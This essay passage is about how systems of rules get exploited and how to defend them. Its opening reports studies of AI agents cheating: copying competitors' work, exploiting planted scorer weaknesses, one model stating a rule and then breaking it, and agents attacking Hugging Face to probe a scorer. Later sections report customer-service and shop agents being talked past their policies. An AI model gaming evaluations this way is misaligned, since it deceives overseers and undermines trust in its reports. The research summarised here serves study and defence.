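Good behaviour in one kind of task did not carry over to others. Claude Fable 5.1 almost never cheated at board games, but in every trial of the office-work task it opened or copied a competitor's finished work. Models also did not always act as they said they should. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next command. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably stop it.

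Studies disagree on whether newer models cheat less. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations on five tests generally became more common with each release until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but cautions that the rates also depend on how many opportunities each test offers. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on programming tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer behave as users had reported. Both may be right, since Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 also cheated little on the programming tasks in *CheatBench* (0% and 10%, respectively).

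In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### Calling the task a puzzle

Mouzouni (2026), in *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, studied the effect of prompts in about 10,000 trials with seven models. The model had to write a simple function, such as one that sorts a list, pass five tests and report its score. The program that ran the tests had a planted weakness: a hidden file could make it report full marks whatever the code did. Every prompt told the model to respect all rules and access policies, and only one other sentence varied. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4, from 50 trials at a time:

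| What the prompt added | Trials with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Nothing to encourage exploring | 0–2% |
| The task is a puzzle and may contain hidden clues | 38–40% |
| The task is a "capture the flag" hacking contest | 32–34% |
| Always check for hidden files | 18% |
| The task is a coding challenge against competitors | 4% |
| List every file on the system | 0% |
| A bonus for success, or dismissal for failure | 0% |

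Mouzouni reports that nine of the 12 kinds of prompt had no detectable effect, including deadlines, flattery, moral justifications and assurances that nothing would have lasting consequences. He suggests that the model chooses actions by whether they belong to its task, rather than by weighing rules against temptations. For example, opening a hidden file is part of solving a puzzle with hidden clues but not of writing a sorting function.

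Mouzouni's counting method makes the 40% hard to interpret. He counted a trial as an exploit if any command contained a word such as "override" or "bypass", so looking at the file counted the same as using it. Looking is a reasonable step for a model that has just read about hidden clues. The count could also miss exploits that avoided those words, and he thinks his rates are probably too low.

The nine negative results rule out large effects but not small ones. If a prompt caused exploits in 5% of trials, a test of 50 trials would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the effect. The tasks were also easy. A model that can write a working sorting function gets full marks honestly, so using the hidden file can't raise its score. The payoff from exploiting, u(f(o′)), is therefore no greater than the payoff from honest work, u(f(o)), and promising a bonus for full marks raises both equally.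 In the chess experiment, by contrast, honest play was almost certain to lose.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the difficulty directly. They hid the solutions to word games and puzzles in files that models could read, and planted bugs in the games' code. Most of the five models they tested cheated more as the games became harder. Pressure had little effect here too: telling a model it would be replaced if it lost barely changed the rate, and Claude and Gemini models cheated less under more pressure. Roth and colleagues also gave three models ten word games in a row, with a memory of the earlier ones. Once a model had used the hidden solution, it almost always did so again.

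Describing Stockfish as unbeatable had a strong effect when threats and bonuses did not, perhaps because it suggested that honest play would fail. A threat only made the consequences of failing worse.

How often a model exploits a weakness also depends on how much effort that takes. Mouzouni planted another weakness that Claude Sonnet 4 could find with a single command. The model exploited it in 12 of 100 trials without any encouragement, despite the instruction to respect the rules, and in 68% of trials when the prompt described a puzzle. A third weakness required the model to find and understand a configuration file, and it exploited that one in only 2% of trials even with the puzzle prompt.

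### Ability and tendency

A model that never exploits a gap may be unable to find it, or may find it and leave it alone. Bondarenko and colleagues asked chat models how an agent might win the chess match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested altering the game program, and o1 predicted that the agent might change the results. Neither model tampered under the standard prompt, so ignorance does not fully explain their restraint.

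A model's general ability does not predict well how often it exploits gaps. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of its tasks and used no exploits, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and used exploits in 0.9% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the closely related DeepSeek-V3, which had not gone through the same reinforcement learning, had a rate of only 0.6%. This suggests that rewarding a model for results can make it more inclined to exploit gaps, but the comparison covers one family of models, and the training may also have made R1-Zero better at finding gaps.

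The clearest way to separate a model's ability to exploit a gap from its tendency to do so is to keep the model and task the same and change only what the prompt allows. In a preliminary experiment on a single task, Mouzouni found that Claude Sonnet 4 exploited a weakness in none of 50 trials with an ordinary prompt. When the prompt dropped the instruction to obey rules and encouraged the model to do anything to succeed, it exploited the weakness in all 50, which shows that it had the ability in both conditions. Across 30 different tasks, a similar prompt raised the rate from 0% to only 27%, so permission doesn't always have such a large effect.

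GPT-4.1 is harder to classify. It solved every programming task but exploited nothing in 1,850 trials, because it never looked outside its own folder. Two smaller versions exploited nothing even with permission to ignore the rules, which suggests that they were unable to. Mouzouni found that the average exploitation rate fell from 9.2% to zero across four OpenAI models released over 11 months, but the last of them was also a very small model, so it too may have been unable to exploit gaps.

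Tests that give a model permission to cheat can also underestimate its ability, because the model may refuse an open request to cheat, as SocioHack's model often did. Finding out what a model can do with a set of rules therefore takes several prompts, including one that just asks for a high score. To learn what it will do in ordinary use, testers need tasks that it cannot easily complete honestly, because otherwise it has little reason to look for a gap.

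## What makes a system of rules harder to exploit?

An exploiter gains by changing an observation from o to o′ when u(f(o′)) − c > u(f(o)), where f is the system's response to an observation, u is the value of that response to the exploiter, and c is the effort or expense of making the change. The owner of the rules can make this harder in several ways. A patch changes the response to a known o′, and secrecy makes the exploiter guess f. Judgement lets a person, or perhaps a language model, consider the circumstances behind the observation. Careful design can make o′ worth no more to the exploiter than o from the start.

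### A default on purpose

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the company defaults. The buyer doesn't have to own the debt, so traders also use swaps to bet on defaults. The standard contract comes from the industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). In North America, its trigger was a missed payment of at least $1 million that the company did not make good within a grace period. The trigger was intended for companies in financial trouble.

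The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) describes a deal that would have separated the two. In 2017 the American housebuilder Hovnanian needed to refinance its debts and at first had little success finding lenders. GSO, an investment firm owned by Blackstone, agreed the following plan with it:

1. GSO bought swaps that would pay out if Hovnanian defaulted. BloombergQuint's *Canyon's Friedman Laments GSO's 'Unseemly' Hovnanian Swaps Deal* (2018) puts the amount at $333 million.
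2. GSO offered Hovnanian financing at below-market rates, which it could afford because it expected to profit from the swaps.
3. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of Hovnanian's own bonds. Hovnanian would skip one interest payment of $1.04 million to this subsidiary and pay all its other bondholders. The missed payment was just large enough to trigger the swaps and far too small to let other lenders demand their money back.
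4. Hovnanian would also issue bonds that paid only 5% interest and ran until 2040, so that they would trade well below their face value. A swap's payout depends on the price of the company's cheapest bond. If that price were 90 cents on the dollar, GSO would collect about $33 million, but at 50 cents it would collect about $166 million.

The money would come from firms that had sold the swaps. One of them, Solus, had sold $260.5 million of protection, and it sued. In January 2018, Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused to stop the deal, because money could compensate Solus later and because ISDA's members could change their own definitions. Robert Pickel, a former head of ISDA, had testified that they could not easily do so. He thought the market needed a bright-line rule, and that a ban on engineered defaults would mean investigating why a company had defaulted.

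A committee of 15 financial firms decides whether a default has occurred. ISDA (2018) confirmed in April that the committee could not consider anyone's intent or good faith, which kept its decisions quick and predictable. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Blackstone Unit Acknowledges Hovnanian Swaps Backlash* reported that Hovnanian skipped the payment on 1 May. The default never triggered the swaps because the two sides settled just before the grace period ended, according to Mondaq's *Decision Time for the ISDA 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Events Protocol*.

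### Rewriting the definition

ISDA's *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* (2019) closed the gap by counting a missed payment as a default only if it results from, or leads to, a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness or finances. The accompanying guidance lists signs, none decisive on its own, that a missed payment fails this test. Examples are that the company had enough cash to pay, that only its own affiliates went unpaid, or that an essential purpose of the arrangement was to trigger a swap.

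A second change lets the contract count a heavily discounted bond at an amount that starts at its issue price and rises to its face value over time, which makes the bond less useful for inflating a payout.

The amendments took effect on 27 January 2020, and more than 1,300 firms applied them to their existing contracts, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020). A lawyer quoted in Bartholomew's *CDS fix seeks support for January lift-off* (2019) said the new terms would make the Hovnanian deal impossible. But the same article reports that an earlier deal with the Spanish gaming company Codere might still have been possible. The amendments also did not cover "orphaning", in which a company moves its debts to another entity and leaves the buyers of swaps paying for protection that may never pay out. An American regulator had counted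 14 incidents of opportunistic trading in these swaps since the start of 2017.

The patch also made it harder for honest buyers to collect. ISDA concedes in its guidance that the new test could exclude some missed payments that nobody arranged in order to trigger a swap. A buyer who once had only to show that a payment was late may now have to argue about why it was late.

Risk.net's *CDSs get subjective* saw some benefit in this uncertainty, since a firm is less likely to finance an expensive scheme if it can't be sure of the payout. By that reasoning, the patch worked by making the rule less precise. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added a broad ban on manipulating swaps based on individual companies' securities. The law firm Alston & Bird (2023) noted that the SEC's guidance addresses orphaning by name. SEC commissioner Peirce (2023) objected that the ban was too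 broad and left traders unsure what they could do.

### Patching in a simulated market

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) used a simulation to study whether firms cluster closer to a legal limit when a regulator makes the limit precise enough for software to apply. In each run, 80 firms spent 240 periods choosing among seven strategies, from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. They learned from their own profits and from successful competitors. The regulator either left the rules alone or changed them in response to what it saw. The table shows averages over the last 30% of each run, from 30 runs per type of regulation.

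| Regulation | Share of firms just inside the limit | Share using edge strategies | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, never changed | 0.367 | 0.830 | 0.175 |
| Precise, never changed | 0.411 | 0.868 | 0.202 |
| Precise, updated after problems | 0.409 | 0.843 | 0.194 |
| Precise, with anti-gaming measures | 0.380 | 0.802 | 0.177 |

Ordinary updates lowered the harm slightly, but firms tended to regroup around the new limit. The anti-gaming version kept the same audit budget but made audits partly random and let the regulator step in when a firm's conduct appeared to be causing harm, even if the firm was inside the limit. This cut the share of edge strategies only from 0.868 to 0.802, and use of the strategy that relied most on loopholes rose from 0.114 to 0.126.

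Most of the reduction in harm came from the check on outcomes. In a smaller set of runs, removing that check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random audits raised it only to 0.179. The damage itself is much closer to what the regulator is meant to respond to, so firms find it harder to fake.

The vague rules limited harm as well as the best precise ones, which suggests that clearer rules aren't always safer. But the simulation can't establish how real firms behave, because its author chose the cost, profit and harm of every strategy. The "edge" category also appears to include open rule-breaking, which a regulator would address more through enforcement than by redesigning the rules.

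Patching had similarly partial effects in the SocioHack and KataGo experiments.

### A limit on every voting rule

There is a proof that patching the rules of an election can never remove every way to exploit them. Suppose nine people choose among A, B and C, and the candidate with the most first choices wins. Ties go to the candidate earlier in the alphabet. Four people put A first and four put B first. The ninth prefers C, then B, then A. An honest vote for C leaves A and B tied at four, so A wins. If the ninth person votes for B instead, B wins, and that person gets their second choice rather than their last.

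A runoff would fix this election. C would drop out, the ninth vote would pass to B, and B would win without anyone lying. But the runoff creates a gap in a different election:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

If everyone votes honestly, B drops out and C beats A by five votes to four. If one of A's supporters ranks B first instead, all three candidates have three votes, and the tie-break eliminates C. C's votes pass to B, who wins. The voter who lied prefers B to C, so lying got them a better result.

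A voting rule that picks one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It states that if at least three candidates can win and voters may rank them in any order, such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favourite always wins.

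Gibbard's version of the theorem applies beyond voting to any procedure, again without chance, in which several people's choices together determine one of three or more outcomes. Unless one person is a dictator, some participant with some set of preferences will have no single strategy that is best whatever the others do. That person can gain by working out what the others are planning.

Allowing chance in a voting rule helps only a little. In 1977 Gibbard showed that strategy-proof lotteries are essentially combinations of rules in which only one voter's ballot has any influence and rules that can elect only one of two fixed candidates. For example, drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is strategy-proof, but it could elect a candidate nearly every voter detests.

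The theorem assumes that people can hold any preferences. If three colleagues are choosing an office temperature, and each is less happy the further it is from their ideal, they can take the middle of their three answers. With ideals of 18, 20 and 23 degrees, the result is 20. The colleague who wants 23 gains nothing by saying 30, because the middle answer is still 20. Majority voting between two options is also strategy-proof. Where the theorem applies, a profitable lie exists in some election, but the voter may need to know everyone else's ballot to find it.

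The theorem also does not apply to every rule-based system. It covers choices among outcomes that people could rank in any order, which is not the case for a pricing program whose traders all want money. The theorem therefore did not imply that Timber Hill's program had to be exploitable.

### Hiding the test

Strategic classification is the study of tests whose subjects can change their features to pass. The school that counted books, for example, could defend itself without keeping its rule secret. A place was worth £2,000 to the parents and a book cost £10. If the school wants the children whose homes had at least 100 books before the rule existed, it can require 299. A family with 100 books needs 199 more, which cost £1,990, so it buys them and comes out £10 ahead. A family with 99 would have to spend £2,000 and would gain nothing. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, although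 some of their parents waste almost the full value of the place on books.

That solution works only if families know the number. If the school keeps it secret, families have to guess it from what happened to their neighbours. A family with 150 books might conclude that 200 is enough, buy 50 more, and be turned away, even though the school wanted its child.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme, Vineet Nair, Itay Eilat, Inbal Talgam-Cohen and Nir Rosenfeld analysed this problem. They defined the price of opacity as the extra errors that the owner of a test makes by hiding it:

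price of opacity = error rate when hidden − error rate when published.

They proved a condition under which keeping the test secret makes it less accurate, so that the owner would do better to publish it. In their experiments, a test designed to withstand gaming became less accurate when the people taking it had to learn it from examples. This happens because the test's requirement assumes that people will adjust to it, while secrecy prevents them from adjusting correctly. A school that required 100 books and could really keep this secret would not have this problem, but Hardt and colleagues doubted that such secrets last.

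Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer made an economic case for opacity in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, an employer wants an employee to work on two tasks but doesn't know which one the employee finds easier. If the employer publishes the pay formula, the employee can put too much effort into the easier task. The employer can discourage this by leaving the employee uncertain how much each task will count toward pay.

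For example, suppose an employee has ten hours to divide between two tasks and will earn £100 for each hour spent on the one that a later coin toss selects. Spending all ten hours on one task will earn either £1,000 or nothing, while spending five on each will earn £500 for certain. The average is the same, so an employee who dislikes risk will divide the time evenly. Ederer and colleagues found that such schemes produce more balanced effort but expose the employee to more risk, for which the employer generally has to pay. The schemes are most attractive when the employer badly needs both tasks done, as with a hospital that must be quick and clean.

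The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different kinds of secrecy. The school's secret is a fixed number that someone can learn or leak, and the school needs good applicants to respond to it. The employer can fully describe the coin toss to the employee without revealing the result, because nobody has tossed the coin yet. The employer also wants the employee to stop tailoring effort to the formula. Its secrecy works like a randomised strategy that an opponent can know completely and still not exploit.

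### Looking to the purpose

A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the essential difference is whether somebody works out what the law requires before or after people act. Legislators do most of this work in advance when they write a rule, but leave it to a court when they write a standard. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and make it harder for people to know in advance what they may do.

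Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends largely on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs £500,000 to write and £100 per case to apply, while a standard costs £50,000 to write and £1,000 per case to apply. The rule saves £900 a case, so it becomes cheaper after 500 cases. But the situations common enough to justify a rule also give exploiters the most chances to exploit it.

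The classic example of a court looking to a rule's purpose is *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another firm. If the company had simply handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. The law made an exception for reorganisations, in which a company transfers assets to another company under the same control. In September 1928 Gregory acted as follows:

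1. She set up a new company.
2. Three days later, her old company transferred the shares to it.
3. Three days after that, she dissolved the new company, which had done no other business, and took the shares.
4. She sold them for about $133,000 and reported a capital gain, which the law taxed more lightly than a dividend.

Each step fitted the statute's definition. The court agreed that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and that her motive did not by itself count against her. But it held that the exception was for reorganising a business, which she had not done. This reasoning required no extra definition and also applied to schemes that nobody had yet invented.

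Unwritten limits can make a system of rules harder to exploit, but they also make its decisions harder to predict. The Norwegian judges in the Timber Hill case split three to two over an unwritten exception, and the cricket board expelled Somerset even though the team's captain had checked with the board beforehand. People who can't tell what is allowed may give up arrangements that a court would have approved, or pay lawyers for opinions that turn out to be wrong.

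Legislators sometimes try to restore some certainty. In 2010 Congress wrote a two-part test for sham transactions into the tax code, with a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer had not disclosed the arrangement. Courts applying the test must still judge whether a transaction had a substantial purpose apart from tax.

### A language model behind the counter

Judgement takes a lot of labour, mainly because a person has to apply it to each case. A language model can read a policy and a person's explanation and decide within seconds, so it might make judgement nearly as easy to apply as a rule. However, an exploiter can try to talk the model into a favourable decision.

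In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Employees talked it into discount codes and into giving goods away, including a tungsten cube. When one employee asked why it offered a staff discount if almost all its customers were staff, the model said it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days. The shop lost money. In a later test in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, reporters persuaded a successor to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation 5.

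In the second phase of Anthropic's shop experiment, the shop used newer models, better record-keeping and compulsory procedures, such as looking up costs before quoting a price, and it mostly avoided losing money. Adding a second AI as manager was less successful, because it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The customers were colleagues and journalists who enjoyed testing the system. Ordinary shoppers would probably have cost the shop less, but people trying to exploit a system have at least as much motivation as these testers did.

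In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) measured how often customer service agents break their employer's policy. They simulated 20 airline cases and 30 retail cases in which a customer wanted something the policy forbade, and ran each case four times. GPT-4o played the customer, with help from other models that had read the policy and planned the conversation. The table shows how often the customer succeeded.

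| Model serving the customer | Airline, single attempt | Airline, at least once in four attempts | Retail, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 85.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 80.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 67.5% | 90.0% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.8% | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 80.0% | 100.0% | 31.7% |

GPT-4o gave simulated customers what the airline's policy forbade in 42.5% of attempts even when they weren't scheming. The retail cases tested one simple rule, that the agent must verify the customer's identity before taking certain actions, whereas what the airline's policy allowed depended on the circumstances of each booking. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the retail and airline results, though the researchers also constructed the two sets of cases differently.

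Reminding the agent of the relevant parts of the policy before every reply reduced the failures, but a customer with four attempts still succeeded more than 80% of the time, averaged across the models. Customers can often try again by opening a new chat, whereas a taxpayer who loses in court can't simply start again with a new judge. A company that relies on a model's judgement should therefore worry about the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

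The models date from 2024, the customers were simulated, and there were only 50 cases, so these rates do not show how current agents perform. The retail results and Anthropic's second phase both suggest having the model talk to the customer and interpret the request, while ordinary software checks the booking record and blocks any refund that the policy doesn't allow. This protects only the parts of the policy that software can check. A person could decide the remaining cases when the amount at stake justifies the expense.

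### Removing the gain

If a system's rules leave nothing to gain from exploiting them, nobody has to detect exploiters. In an ordinary sealed auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Someone who values a painting at £100 and bids £100 can never profit, so bidders offer less than the item is worth to them and try to guess how low they can bid and still win. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed an alternative in which the highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The table shows what a bidder who values the painting at £100 would gain in this second-price auction.

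| Highest rival bid | Bidding £90 | Bidding £100 | Bidding £120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80 | £20 | £20 | £20 |
| £95 | 0 | £5 | £5 |
| £110 | 0 | 0 | −£10 |

An honest bid is never worse than the alternatives in any row. The bid determines whether the bidder wins, but a rival's bid determines the price. Bidding too low can only make the bidder lose a painting worth buying, and bidding too high can only make them win a painting at a loss. The auction is therefore strategy-proof, meaning that even a bidder who knows all the rules and all the other bids can't gain by bidding dishonestly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out because the designer can assume that every bidder would rather pay less.

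The protection has limits. Two bidders can agree that one of them will bid low, and a dishonest seller can invent a bid just below the highest one. The public may also object to the result. New Zealand sold radio licences this way in 1990, and one firm that had bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. The firm might have bid less under other rules, but the public thought the government had given away the NZ$99,994 difference.

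The same approach would have protected Timber Hill. If the program in the earlier example had moved its prices by half a krone for every 2,000 shares, the six small purchases would have raised them by only 0.15 kroner. The trader would have lost 1,670 kroner on the same sequence of trades instead of making 4,800. In 2004 Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl proved more generally that if trades move prices permanently and in the same way at all times, this kind of profit is impossible only when the price change is proportional to the number of shares traded.

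Dropping the double goal likewise removed the gain from scoring an own goal as Barbados did, but it also removed whatever extra reward the organisers had meant the double goal to give.

The hard part is knowing everything that participants could gain. Under Hovnanian's bond contracts alone, skipping a payment to its own subsidiary was pointless. The profit came from credit default swaps between other firms, so a designer who had studied only the bonds would have found nothing to fix.

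### Matching the defence to the gap

Removing the gain is usually the best choice when it is possible, because it doesn't depend on catching anyone. The table matches each kind of gap with its best defence. These matches are starting points, since one case can involve several gaps. ISDA, for example, dealt with a false sign by adding judgement, because the only way to stop traders from gaining when a company defaulted was to abolish the swaps.

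| Kind of gap | Defence that suits it | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false sign satisfies the trigger condition | Remove the gain from producing the sign | A pricing program responds in proportion to the size of a trade | The designer must know what people can gain, including from other contracts |
| Two rules conflict | Patch the rules to state which one prevails | Cricket's rule on dangerous light overrides the rule on full allotments | Exploiters look for the next conflict |
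| No rule covers the case | Let someone judge by the rules' purpose | A captain sends every fielder to the boundary | People cannot be sure in advance what is allowed |
| A running total or average crosses a threshold | Decide at random afterwards which measures or periods count | An employee divides time between two tasks | Honest people bear more risk and may find the result unfair |
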